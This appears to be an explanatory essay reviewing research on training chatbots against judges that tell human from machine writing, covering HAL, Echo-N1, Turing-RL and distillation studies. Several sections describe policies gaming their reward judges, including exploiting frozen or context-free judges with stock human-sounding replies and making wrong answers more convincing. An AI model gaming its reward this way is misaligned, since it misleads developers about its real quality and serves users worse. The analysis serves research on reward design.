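The formula also shows why developers should keep retraining the judge. Suppose 2% of people's replies begin with "aw no", but only 0.1% of the chatbot's do. The ideal score for the phrase is 0.02/0.021, or about 0.95. If the chatbot then starts half its replies with "aw no", a retrained judge would lower the score to about 0.04, while a frozen judge would still give 0.95.

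### Judges that keep learning

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a frozen judge with one that keeps learning. The judge distinguished a small model's answers from those of the larger model it was learning to imitate, rather than from human writing. With the frozen judge, the small model started gaming the score after about 300 training steps, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens. Training stayed stable for thousands of steps when the judge kept learning.

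Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, tested what a model learns when its only reward comes from a continually retrained judge. They trained the model to fix bugs, using 22,000 human fixes as examples. People usually change only a few tokens, and the model learned to do the same, but it didn't fix more bugs. The researchers suggest that small edits are easy to see in the examples, while correctness is only implicit.

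This is direct evidence that style can be easier to learn than substance, at least in code. Damani and colleagues then set the judge's score to 0 whenever a program failed its tests. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and the edits stayed small. A model rewarded only for passing the tests also became more accurate, but it rewrote whole programs.

A human-or-machine judge can therefore be a useful safeguard alongside another reward. The same researchers trained models to write stories that an LLM judge would prefer to human ones. With that reward alone, more than half of the stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. Adding the human-or-machine judge brought the mix of styles closer to people's, and the win rate against human stories still rose from 2% to 22%.

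The judge read summaries of each story's plot, style and tone, because a judge that read the full text relied heavily on length and made story lengths swing up and down during training. Chatbot developers could try something similar by giving the judge a description of what each reply does that omits its spelling and capitalisation. But conversation has no equivalent of the tests that check whether a program works. ATT multiplied its judge's score by a score for fitting the context, but a policy could game that second score too.

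*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) compares nine open-weight LLMs writing social media replies. Settings that made the replies harder to detect as AI-written also made them less similar in meaning to the real human replies. This shows that being hard to detect and matching what a person said can conflict. It doesn't prove the replies got worse, since many different replies can be good.

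For dialogue, the most developed recent example of adversarial training is a simulated user. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), in *DIAL*, wanted to test a mental-health chatbot without exposing real people to its mistakes. They first trained a 70-billion-parameter model on real users' messages, then improved it in three rounds. In each round:

1. The simulator chatted with mental-health chatbots.
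2. A new judge learned to tell the simulated conversations from real ones, updating its estimate after every user message.
3. The researchers found the two messages in each conversation that had most damaged its realism, and sampled eight alternatives to each.
4. They used DPO to train the simulator to prefer the best alternatives.

A message's reward is the change it causes in log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the judge's probability that the conversation is real. A message that raises p from 0.5 to 0.8 gets a reward of log 4, or about 1.39. The judge reads the whole conversation up to that point, so it can penalise the repetition of a phrase that would look natural if used once.

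Annotators identified the real conversation in 67% of pairs before these rounds but in 55% afterwards, even though they were members of the team and knew the simulators' quirks. The judges were more accurate on longer conversations. After the third round, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth was 0.06 at the first turn and 0.34 at the tenth. A chatbot that passes as human for one message may therefore still be detectable in a longer chat.

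The simulator also became better at predicting how often chatbots fail with real users. Across 14 chatbots, the correlation between failure rates with simulated and real users rose from 0.53 to 0.82 after two rounds, and was 0.78 after three. Realistic users can be uncooperative, and unmodified LLMs had been too compliant to expose many of the chatbots' failures.

Zhu and colleagues argue that using DPO in separate rounds naturally prevents gaming. This claim seems too strong, since DPO can also over-optimise a reward. Replacing the judge after each round probably helps more. Zhu and colleagues trained each new judge only on the latest simulator's conversations, whereas Wolf and colleagues got their best results by keeping all the old data.

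### HAL's human-likeness score

HAL replaces the neural judge's single verdict with a short list of traits and weights, which makes it much easier to see what raises the score. Hasan and colleagues derived it from an earlier Turing-test study in which people chatted with a human and a chatbot and guessed which was which. They kept the 557 games in which both conversations had at least 50 words. Participants guessed correctly in only 54.6% of those games.

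GPT-5 read each pair of conversations, guessed which involved the human, and listed three to five traits behind its guess. It was right 64.8% of the time. The researchers grouped its 2,735 statements by meaning and used an LLM to condense them into 32 traits. GPT-5 then rated every conversation on each trait from 1 to 5, and logistic regression found the weights that best separated people from chatbots. When the researchers kept only the 16 traits with the largest weights, positive or negative, and fitted the weights again, accuracy fell only from 77.5% to 77.1%.

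If aᵢ is the rating for trait i and wᵢ is its weight, then

human-likeness = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₁₆a₁₆ − 2.662.

A score of 0 corresponds to a 50% probability that the speaker is human. These are some of the weights:

| Trait | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keeps replies brief and casual | 1.37 |
| Makes small typos and uses loose punctuation | 0.71 |
| Types in lowercase | 0.47 |
| Builds on the other person's message | 0.31 |
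| Sometimes gets impatient and ends the chat | 0.26 |
| Stays on topic | −0.18 |
| Uses slang and abbreviations | −0.22 |
| Asks natural follow-up questions | −0.43 |
| Uses natural, idiomatic phrasing | −0.73 |

The three largest positive weights are mostly for surface style. Nine of the 16 traits have negative weights, even though GPT-5 listed all 16 as signs of a human. Hasan and colleagues explain that the regression weights traits by how well they separate people from chatbots in the data. Some chatbots may have overdone slang and jokes while trying to pass as human. GPT-5's mistakes may also have contributed. There are almost five statements per game, so the researchers seem to have kept those from games GPT-5 got wrong, in which the traits it called human belonged to the chatbot.

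The weights are also hard to interpret individually. Each shows a trait's effect when the other 15 stay the same, but brief, casual messages often contain slang. So the negative weight for slang doesn't necessarily mean that people used less of it than chatbots did.

The traits that Hasan and colleagues dropped include showing brief empathy, keeping personal details consistent, and answering directly while keeping track of the context. These traits matter in conversation, but they added little to the regression's ability to separate people from chatbots. A model trained on HAL gets no direct reward for them.

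### Scoring the cat replies

HAL rates a speaker's side of a whole conversation, but the example below applies its formula to the cat replies. Reply C was formal and suggested contacting animal shelters. Reply B was casual and changed the subject to hobbies. The ratings are invented, and the other 12 traits stay fixed.

| Trait | Rating for C | Rating for B | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief and casual | 2 | 5 | +4.12 |
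| Lowercase | 1 | 5 | +1.88 |
| Typos and loose punctuation | 1 | 5 | +2.83 |
| Builds on the message | 5 | 1 | −1.25 |
| **Total** | | | **+7.58** |

Switching from C to B raises the score by about 7.6. For comparison, Hasan and colleagues tested HAL on 146 medical conversations and found an average gap of 3.02 between human and AI patients. Ignoring the cat lowers the score by only about a seventh of what B gains from its style.

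B would also beat A, the casual reply that asked about shelters. If A gets a 5 for brevity and for building on the message, but a 1 for lowercase and typos, B scores about 3.5 points higher.

Some of the other traits would change in practice. B's emoticon and its use of "u" could lower its score by up to 1.9 points. But if B's rating for natural follow-up questions fell from 5 to 1, its score would rise by 1.7 points, more than it lost by ignoring the user's message.

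This calculation shows what the formula permits, not what HAL's trained models did. The formula would give an even higher score to a reply that combined B's typing with A's question about shelters, as long as the follow-up trait stayed fixed. A model that can write such a reply can therefore score well without ignoring the cat.

### What training on HAL did

Hasan and colleagues used HAL's scores to choose 7,175 pairs of generated doctor–patient conversations, then used DPO to train seven models on them, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models' human-likeness scores rose, and most were still rising when training ended. In Qwen2.5-14B, the trait that changed most was brevity, which has the largest weight. Its ratings for follow-up questions and staying on topic also became less varied.

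The models learned from a fixed set of conversations, so they couldn't keep trying new replies until they found one that HAL overrated, which probably limited gaming. Reinforcement learning on the same score would be a harder test.

To test whether people noticed a difference, the researchers recruited 69 participants to play doctors. Each participant chatted with pairs of simulated patients and rated which one was more human-like on a five-point scale that allowed ties and partial wins. This produced 326 valid comparisons.

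| Model | Win rate | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B trained with HAL | 61.8% | 1,557 |
| Qwen2.5-14B before training | 53.6% | 1,519 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 34.3% | 1,424 |

The win rates combine results against both opponents, so the HAL model didn't necessarily beat the original 61.8% of the time. The difference in their Elo ratings implies that the HAL model's win rate against the original is about 55%, a modest improvement based on only about 108 direct comparisons.

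The researchers asked which chatbot seemed more human, not which was better. When 55 participants described how they had decided, 24 mentioned naturalness, 22 brevity, 18 recognisable signs of AI such as em dashes, 17 excessive politeness, 12 casual language, and 11 imperfections such as filler words. Fourteen said they relied on intuition.

Hasan and colleagues point out that these criteria resemble HAL's traits. This resemblance supports HAL as a measure of what makes people think a chatbot is human. But if participants rely on the same surface cues as the metric, their verdicts can't show whether a model has learned only those cues.

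Tests of emotional intelligence provide some independent evidence. After training, Llama 3.2 3B improved from 33.7 to 46.8 on EQ-Bench 3, and Llama 3.1 8B from 40.8 to 49.0. Qwen2.5-14B, the model in the human test, fell from 54.7 to 52.3, although it improved slightly on both parts of another test, EmoBench. The 32- and 72-billion-parameter models changed by less than a point on EQ-Bench 3. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the paper gives two scores after training, one lower than before and one higher.

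These results make a general loss of emotional reasoning unlikely. They don't show whether the simulated patients remembered their symptoms, answered the doctor's questions or gave enough detail, which matter more for training medical students.

### Echo-N1 and the judge that ignored context

Echo-N1, the companion chatbot introduced earlier, was trained with reinforcement learning. Its first reward came from existing LLMs prompted to judge whether a person had written a reply. The reward kept rising while the policy wrote increasingly strange text. One example was a breathless speech about secular morality that ended by repeating the word "you". Gemini 2.5 Pro reported 95% confidence that a human had written it, and cited the speech's loss of control as evidence of real emotion.

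Zhang and colleagues collected outputs like this as a set of hard cases, then trained two judges of their own. One was given only the reply, and the other was also given the conversation before it. The table shows how often each judge was right.

| Judge | Ordinary test set | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 42.1% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5, prompted | 43.7% | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted | 50.7% | 32.3% |
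| Trained judge without context | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| Trained judge with context | 89.5% | 31.3% |

The developers found that only the judge with context was usable, even though the judge without context did slightly better on the ordinary test set and far better on the hard cases. When they used the judge without context in training, the policy gamed it severely, producing natural-sounding replies that ignored the logic of the conversation.

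A judge that scores a reply without the conversation before it gives "aw no im so sorry :(" the same score whether the user has lost a cat or won a prize. If that reply has the highest score, a policy can maximise its reward by using it every time. Even a judge that is very good at telling human sentences from machine ones can have this weakness, and its test accuracy won't reveal the problem unless the test includes human-sounding replies in the wrong conversations.

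Zhang and colleagues trained the judge that saw the context partly on altered conversations. They replaced the last reply in human conversations with one written by an LLM, and they swapped the last user messages between conversations while leaving the replies in place. The judge therefore had to assess whether a reply followed from what came before.

More surprisingly, it mistook more than two-thirds of the hard cases for human writing. One possible reason is that the hard cases came from attacks on other judges. They test whether old exploits work on a new judge, but don't show which exploits would emerge when a policy is trained on it. The speech about morality also appears without any preceding conversation, so a judge that relied on context may have had little information for classifying it. The policy may also have rarely written anything like the hard cases during the later training,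 so the judge's errors on them would have done little harm.

Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the policy gamed either trained judge, so it's hard to say how much better the judge with context was. But other research supports the general lesson. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on a standard benchmark can be misleading if the benchmark's outputs differ from those the policy writes during training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), reward models that were more accurate on RewardBench 2, a popular benchmark, tended to produce less improvement in the language models trained with them. Accuracy on examples from the training prompts predicted improvement much better.

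Echo-N1's all-or-nothing reward may also have helped. The policy received 1 if the judge rated "human" more likely than "machine", and 0 otherwise, so once a reply passed, adding more typos or slang couldn't raise its reward. The developers didn't test this for human-likeness, but in experiments with a separate reward for empathy, gaming began later with all-or-nothing scores than with continuous ones.

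### Did Echo-N1 become a better conversation partner?

The finished model scored higher on human-likeness, which is one part of the public benchmark CharacterEval, but lower on an in-house test of conversational reasoning. In that test, the model reads 15 rounds of conversation and writes the next reply. It has to remember what the user said, keep track of time, use common sense, and avoid confusing itself with the user.

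| Stage | Human-likeness | Conversational reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.85 | 45.5% |
| After supervised training | 3.08 | 29.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 3.12 | 34.6% |

All of the decline in reasoning and most of the rise in human-likeness happened during supervised training, before the human-or-machine judge played any part, so gaming the judge's score did not cause the decline. Reasoning partly recovered during reinforcement learning, when the judge was in use.

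Zhang and colleagues blame the mix of supervised training data. High-quality companion conversations made up only 4.45% of the data, while role-play, which differs considerably from companionship, dominated. This is plausible, but they don't report testing it by training on a different mix.

The test also appears to be small, since all the published percentages would fit a set of 55 questions. If so, the model answered 25 correctly at the start, 16 after supervised training and 19 at the end. That final gain of three questions would be too small to show that reinforcement learning improved reasoning.

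The policy also received the empathy reward during reinforcement learning. An LLM evaluator preferred the finished model to the supervised one in 65.9% of comparisons, but either the empathy reward or the human-or-machine judge could have produced that improvement. Separating their effects would require training the same supervised model once with both rewards and once with only the empathy reward.

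## Whether successful imitation also improves content

Echo-N1 sounded more human after training but did worse on a test of conversational reasoning. A defender of human-likeness scores could answer that it didn't imitate people well enough. People usually remember what a friend told them ten minutes ago, so a careful judge will mark down a chatbot that forgets. If no judge can tell a chatbot's replies from a person's, the replies must match people's in substance as well as style, because any difference in substance would give some judge a way to tell them apart.

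The best argument for human-likeness scores is that successfully imitating how people write also improves content. This is true within limits, which basic probability theory shows.

### What the best possible judge guarantees

Suppose a judge sees a context and one reply, which is equally likely to come from a person or from the model. Let S be the set of replies that the judge calls human, h(S) the share of people's replies that fall in S, and π(S) the share of the model's. The judge's accuracy is

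½ + ½ · (h(S) − π(S)).

The best possible judge calls a reply human whenever people are more likely than the model to give it. The difference h(S) − π(S) then equals the total variation distance between the two sources,

TV(h, π) = ½ · Σ |h(r|c) − π(r|c)|,

where the sum runs over all possible replies. The distance is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never give the same reply. The best judge's advantage over guessing is half of it.

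In an earlier example, people answered the message about the missing cat with good wishes 50% of the time, a question 30% and a condolence 20%. If a model offers good wishes 80% of the time and each of the others 10%, the distance between its replies and people's is 0.3. The best judge labels good wishes as machine-written and the other two kinds of reply as human, and is right 65% of the time.

For any kind of reply, such as useful ones, the shares that people and the model produce can differ by at most the total variation distance (TV). If the best possible judge correctly identifies whether a person or the model wrote a reply only 52% of the time, TV is 0.04. So if 60% of people's replies are useful, between 56% and 64% of the model's must be, even if nobody rewarded the model for being useful.

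A margin of 4 points still allows rare failures, such as dangerous advice in 4% of replies. A chatbot that gave useful replies more often than people do would also have to become less useful to pass.

### Judges that see only some features

A real judge relies on the features it can see and understand. If φ(c, r) stands for those features of a context and reply, the judge's best accuracy is

½ + ½ · TV(h_φ, π_φ),

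where h_φ and π_φ are the distributions of those features in people's replies and the model's. A model that holds this judge to 50% must match people on φ, but it can differ from them in any other way.

Suppose 80% of people's replies are casual and 60% are useful, while a chatbot's replies are just as often casual but never useful. A judge that notices only tone will be right half the time about whether a person or the chatbot wrote a reply, but one that recognises useful replies can be right 80% of the time. Seeing the context also helps a judge tell them apart, as Echo-N1's judge without context showed.

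A judge that has the text must also understand it to assess its content. For example, a judge that can't do arithmetic can't tell a right sum from a wrong one, so a system can fool it whether or not its sums are right.

*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* reports an experiment in which a judge of this limited kind chose the replies. Each model wrote 20 replies to a social media post. A classifier picked the reply most likely to pass as human, using features such as word count, punctuation, emoji, sentiment and toxicity. A second procedure picked the reply closest in meaning to the one the real user had posted. The table gives the median similarity in meaning to the real reply, where higher is closer.

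| Platform | Original prompt, no selection | Improved prompt, picked by the classifier | Improved prompt, picked for meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| X | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Reddit | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.36 |

The two procedures picked the same reply only about 5–10% of the time, compared with 5% by chance, so choosing for human-like features was almost unrelated to choosing for content. Selecting for those features doesn't seem to have damaged content much, since replies from the improved prompt were about as far from the real ones without selection. A stronger classifier that read the full text became less accurate, typically by 5 to 10 percentage points, but never fell to 50%.

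The near-chance overlap is more informative than the similarity scores, because a judge sensitive to content should have agreed with the second procedure more often.

### Judges with few turns

A judge who sees one message may miss a difference that becomes clear over twenty. Suppose 20% of people's messages end in a question, compared with 40% of a chatbot's. A judge who knows these rates can be right 60% of the time from a single message. With 20 independent messages, the judge can be right about 84% of the time by calling the writer a machine whenever six or more end in a question.

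Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, tested how much extra turns help real judges. They point out that nobody can directly check whether a model matches its target in every context, because there are infinitely many, so they propose the Generalized Turing Test, in which a judge chooses what to ask. Model A passes against model B if B, as the judge, can't tell A's imitation of B from another copy of B.

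The test covered nine LLMs. When Gemini 3.1 Pro imitated Claude Opus 4.6, Claude's success rate as judge rose from 40% with one turn to 90% with three or more. When Claude imitated Gemini, Gemini's success rate rose from 20% to between 70% and 80% within three to five turns. Extra turns didn't help Ministral 8B, a much smaller model, which Gemini fooled almost every time regardless of the number of turns.

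A success rate of 20% would be far below chance if half the games involved a real copy, so these figures may cover only games with an imitator. In that case, judges that became more likely over time to call any partner an imitator would also have seemed to improve. Even so, the contrast between Claude and Ministral suggests that a longer conversation helps only a judge that can recognize the signs of imitation.

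Models with strong general ability aren't always good judges. GPT-5.4 ranked between first and fourth on three outside leaderboards, but in the main experiment it judged correctly only 55% of the time, compared with 81% for Gemini. GPT-5.4 was also the best imitator, fooling other models in 91% of games.

Ranking the models by their combined scores as imitators and judges gave much the same order as standard benchmarks do. This suggests that fooling a good judge takes ability, which gives some support to defenders of imitation. But the comparison is between finished models, and the stronger ones are better at most things, so it doesn't show that training a model to imitate makes it more capable.

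The judges' questions also matter. Mitropolsky and colleagues analysed 2,817 games and found that 62.6% included at least one question about substance (mathematics, logic, science, coding or facts) and 88.5% at least one about style or identity. Human judges test substance far less. In recent Turing tests that Mitropolsky and colleagues cite, people used logic or mathematics in 3% of conversations and other general-knowledge questions in under 6%. A chatbot could pass most of those conversations without being tested on its knowledge.

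Judges in a live conversation can also identify a machine by cues unrelated to the content of its replies. In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022), judges questioned a person and GPT-3.5 Turbo through a phone app and identified the machine every time, although they had found the task much harder in an earlier test. The researchers had limited the length of the model's replies and added delays to imitate typing, but differences in length and timing remained. A system trained to fool those judges might first have improved its timing rather than its content.

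### Turing-RL: training a model to pass as a particular user

The best evidence from open conversation comes from Turing-RL, a method that Wang and colleagues compared with their similarity reward. They used the same starting model and the same large judge, Qwen3.5-397B, and again trained one version for chats with AI assistants and one for Reddit. For Turing-RL, however, the judge rated each generated message against the real one on a scale from 1 (the real message is definitely the human one) to 7 (the generated message is definitely the human one).

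If s is the judge's rating, the reward is

(min(s, 5) − 1) / 6.

The cap at 5 addresses a problem from early runs, in which the policy wrote messages that the judge rated much more human than the real ones. A perfect imitation should get a 4, which means the judge can't tell it from the real message. With the cap, a 7 earns no more than a 5. But a 5 earns more than a 4 (0.67 compared with 0.5), so the policy still gains a little by seeming more human than the user.

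Training also used the same length penalty as the similarity reward. In the chat version, a message between 0.6 and 1.4 times the real length is not penalized, and very short messages are penalized more heavily than very long ones. This blocks the easiest way to achieve a casual style, which is to write less.

The judge's instructions also give substance a large role. The judge scores each message from 0 to 1 on three criteria: whether it responds to something in the conversation, whether this user would plausibly have the message's goal, and whether the style and length fit. It then subtracts penalties for copying, speaking from the wrong person's position, attacking claims nobody made, and sounding like an assistant, and the result determines the rating.

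The cat replies show how much this changes. They are scored below as attempts to imitate the person who wrote the reference reply about getting another pet. The criterion scores are invented and include no penalties.

| Reply | Responds to the conversation | Plausible goal | Style | Total | Rating | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference reply | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | | |
| A (casual, useful) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 4 | 0.50 |
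| B (casual, drops the cat) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2 | 0.17 |
| C (formal, useful) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 3 | 0.33 |

B beat both A and C under HAL's formula, but here it comes last because it loses more by dropping the subject of the cat than it gains from casual typing. Wang and colleagues' judge can therefore require a match in substance, if it follows its instructions and judges those qualities correctly. The instructions do allow a change of subject if this user often makes one, which is reasonable for a simulator.

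When people tried to pick out the real user's message in chat, they chose the Turing-trained model's message 57% of the time, compared with 50% for the similarity-trained model. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.022). On Reddit, the rates were 50% and 52%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.61). Each percentage is based on 600 judgements.

The 57% result suggests that people could still distinguish the Turing-trained model's messages from real ones. If they couldn't, they would have chosen the model's messages half the time, but the confidence interval runs from 52% to 62%. Participants apparently detected a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it, so reversing their verdicts would have made them right 57% of the time. By this strict standard, the model trained on content similarity did better in chat, and the Turing-trained model may still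 have seemed slightly more human than real people.

Turing training also improved content, at least on the measures available. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which played no part in training, rated the Turing-trained model's messages about as similar in content to the real ones as those from the model trained for similarity, and rated both above messages from the model before reinforcement learning. The result also held on a different kind of conversation, in which users were trying to complete tasks. Average similarity there was 0.319 after Turing training, 0.313 after similarity training and 0.179 before reinforcement learning.

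However, similarity was low in absolute terms. One version of the Turing-trained model scored only 4.7% in chat and 3.3% on Reddit, so its scores had little room to fall. Claude also rated how specifically each message engaged with the conversation and fitted the user's history. In chat, the Turing-trained model scored higher on this measure than the real users did. This is good evidence that it wasn't relying on stock replies, but it is also another difference between the model and the people it was imitating.

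Wang and colleagues also compared Claude with human judges on 50 users in each setting, taking the majority verdict of about six people for each user. Claude identified the real message at least as accurately as people did in most cases, and about equally well for the Turing-trained chat model. The human verdicts are an important check, but the task was demanding and the judges had limited time and attention. They saw an average of about 1,300 words of history and context for each chat user, and typically spent about 34 seconds on the final judgement.

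The researchers warn that a simulator might learn to exploit its judge's blind spots instead of becoming more human-like. The human results make a crude exploit unlikely, since one that fools Qwen probably wouldn't also fool people. But a blind spot shared by Qwen, Claude and hurried readers would go unnoticed. The tests also covered only one message at a time, and Zhu and colleagues found that their simulated users became easier to detect as conversations went on.

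Turing-RL's results show that training for indistinguishability can leave content intact or improve it, at least with a strong judge and explicit penalties. Training on a weaker judge can go very badly, as it did for Gandhi and colleagues, whose judge-trained models never won a comparison with a real reply.

### Imitating a stronger model

Researchers have studied a related question by training small models to imitate larger ones, where they can measure ability with ordinary tests. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on conversations with ChatGPT. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

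The models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the imitation model also did so 81% of the time, up from 13% before training. A second answer from ChatGPT was also a list 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%. The crowdworkers had limited knowledge, and confident, well-organised answers were enough to satisfy them.

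Gudibande and colleagues also trained the same model only on ChatGPT's answers to factual questions like those in the test, and its accuracy rose to 27%. Imitation can therefore improve content when the examples focus on it. They argue that imitation failed more broadly because fine-tuning mostly draws out knowledge a model already has. A small model can learn the form of ChatGPT's answers from a few examples, but not all the facts behind them.

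Later methods have done better. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* trained student models to fool a judge while the judge kept learning to tell their answers from GPT-5-Chat's. Human evaluators usually preferred these students to the same models before training and to students trained only to copy GPT-5-Chat's answers. The copying students shared more of GPT-5-Chat's phrases but scored lower, so training against the judge had improved more than wording. However, GPT-4o scored the best student, a 14-billion-parameter model, at 52.1 on the main test and GPT-5-Chat at 51.7. A model that small is very unlikely to be more capable than GPT-5-Chat, so GPT-4o's scores probably miss some of the difference between them.

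On reasoning tasks, *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) also reports strong gains from training a policy to produce expert-like answers while a judge learns to tell them from real expert answers. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a judge trained only to separate expert answers from a model's will tend to learn style. To prevent this, they labelled the model's own answers as good examples if they reached the expert's conclusion, and added errors to expert answers to make bad examples, so that the judge couldn't separate good from bad by style alone.

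In seven of nine combinations of model and task, the best version of the method beat fine-tuning on the expert answers. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 85.8% with the method and 70.1% with fine-tuning. The method depends on knowing whether two answers reach the same conclusion, which is easy in arithmetic but rarely possible in conversation.

### Asking a stronger model "Did you write this?"

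*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that learning to imitate can also improve ability. A small student model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answered questions in four areas: common sense (CommonsenseQA), school mathematics (GSM8K), Python programming (KodCode) and database queries (Spider). A much stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, judged whether it had written each answer itself, and the student's reward was the log probability the judge assigned to "yes". The student was never shown a correct answer, and the judge generated none during training.

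The researchers give two conditions under which such training might be expected to work. The judge must be better than the student at the task, and it must attribute its own answers to itself more often than it does the student's. Both conditions held in all four areas. DeepSeek was between 26 and 41 percentage points more accurate than the student.

After training, the student fooled the judge more often, and its accuracy on new questions rose in all four areas and all twelve training runs. Asking the judge directly whether each answer was correct gave similar results in three areas, but one run failed in the fourth.

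To find out what the judge was responding to, the researchers took 100 correct answers in each area and edited them in two ways. One edit made the answer wrong while changing as little text as possible, for example by replacing a final 796 with 797. The other added a label such as "Candidate response" at the top and left the answer unchanged. This is a form of the substitution test that changes substance and style separately. The last two columns convert the average changes in the reward into factors.

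| Area | Accuracy before training | Gain in percentage points | Making the answer wrong divided the judge's probability by | Adding the label changed it by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 57.9% | 12.4 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Mathematics | 55.7% | 13.0 | 12 | 2.2 |
| Programming | 38.8% | 5.4 | 17 | 1.8 |
| Database queries | 47.9% | 11.9 | 72 | 1.8 |

Correctness mattered more than the label in every case, even though the judge was asked only who wrote the answer. The reward also gave partial credit, which a reward based only on passing the tests would not. When two programs both failed their tests, the one that passed more individual checks got the higher reward 61.8% of the time.

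These edits are a narrow test, as the researchers acknowledge. In the mathematics and common-sense answers, changing only the conclusion made it contradict the working above it, and the contradiction may have affected the judge's output. Adding a single line also changes the style less than rewriting the whole answer in another model's voice would. Even so, the added line roughly doubled or halved the judge's probability, which could easily decide which of two equally correct answers ranks higher.

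The student also learned to make its wrong answers more convincing. Between its first and second pass through the database questions, the judge's average probability for incorrect queries rose from 0.36–0.40 to 0.47–0.49, while the average for correct queries stayed near 0.95.

A further experiment replaced DeepSeek with GPT-5 Mini, whose probabilities aren't available. The researchers put the question to it ten times per answer and based the reward on the share of "yes" verdicts. With one run in each area, accuracy rose by 13.3 points in common sense, 6.9 in programming and 15.6 in database queries. In mathematics, the share of "yes" verdicts rose from 84.9% to 88.0%, but measured accuracy fell from 55.7% to 33.1%.

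Part of that fall came from formatting. The student had started writing its final answers in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics. The automatic grader didn't accept it, though a human reader might not have minded. A more serious problem was that, from the start, GPT-5 Mini accepted about 85% of the student's answers when only about 56% were correct. If the training and test questions were equally hard, at least 29% of the answers must have been wrong but accepted. When a judge already accepts so many wrong answers, correcting them adds little reward, and the remaining reward can come from features such as notation.

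Format drift also occurs without imitation. In one run, the student trained on DeepSeek's verdicts about correctness began wrapping its database queries in explanatory text and scored 0%. The mathematics run differed in that the imitation score rose while the measured result got much worse, so the score alone would have looked like progress.

In the same study, the researchers also tried a more literal Turing test, in which DeepSeek compared one of its own answers with the student's and had to pick the one it had written. In mathematics, the student's answer received 66 percentage points more probability when it came first. This effect obscured most of the difference between the answers, so the researchers didn't train on this version. Wang and colleagues' judge also compares pairs. They randomise the order to prevent a consistent bias, but the order still adds noise to individual rewards.

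### Why conversation with people is different

DeepSeek, the judge in the October study, could solve the problems itself and treated its own answers as usually right, so it took a wrong sum as evidence that another model had written the answer. A judge looking for a human author has no such reason to favour good replies, since people forget things, miss the point and give bad advice. In some settings, a mistake can even raise a human-likeness score. HAL gives a positive weight to typos, and Gemini took the loss of control in Echo-N1's strange speech as a sign of real emotion.

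It also matters whether the imitator is less capable than what it imitates. A 1.5-billion-parameter model has a lot to gain by becoming more like DeepSeek V4 Flash, as Li and colleagues' 2017 chatbot had by becoming more like people. A current LLM may have much less to gain from imitating people.

Imitation may not improve substance even when the results can be checked. Damani and colleagues' bug-fixing model learned to make edits as small as human ones but didn't fix more bugs. Its judge had been trained only on examples of human fixes, whereas DeepSeek could already program well. The difference between the two results suggests that the judge itself must be able to recognise good work.

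A judge with the full transcript can check some of the substance of a conversation, such as whether a chatbot remembered that the cat ran away on Sunday, contradicted itself about its own plans, or asked a question the user had already answered. People usually get these things right, so a judge of human-likeness has good reason to reward the better reply on these points. It has much less basis for preferring the reply with better advice when both are coherent and plausibly human.

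## Human-likeness, human preference and quality

If a developer's judge can't tell which of two plausible replies gives better advice, the developer might ask people which one they prefer. Preferring a reply is different from thinking it sounds human, and neither shows which reply would help the user more.

### Three targets

The table ranks three of the cat replies on each target. The rankings are invented, but they seem plausible.

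| Reply | Sounding human | Being preferred | Being good for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (casual, useful) | 2nd | 1st | joint 1st |
| B (casual, drops the cat) | 1st | 3rd | 3rd |
| C (formal, useful) | 3rd | 2nd | joint 1st |

B reads most like a person texting, while C could come from a help desk. Most people would probably like A best because it is friendly and useful. But A and C make the same suggestion, so they are equally helpful for finding the cat.

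Preference and benefit can also conflict. A worried owner might prefer "Don't worry, she'll be home by tonight" to all three replies, and then not phone the shelters. People state a preference right after reading a reply, but the reply's benefit can depend on what they do next.

A better metric doesn't close these gaps. Let H be how human a reply sounds, G how good it is for the user, and ρ the correlation between them. If a metric M equals H plus random error that is unrelated to both H and G, then

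corr(M, G) = corr(M, H) · ρ.

If ρ, the correlation between human-likeness and quality, is 0.3, raising the metric's correlation with human-likeness from 0.5 to 1 only raises its correlation with quality from 0.15 to 0.3. If ρ is negative, a more accurate metric is a worse guide to quality. In the table, the rank correlation between sounding human and being good for the user is −0.87, so a perfect measure of human-likeness would rank the least useful reply first. The usual value of ρ can't be estimated from three hand-picked replies, and it probably varies with the task and with how good the chatbot already is.

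### Passing as human

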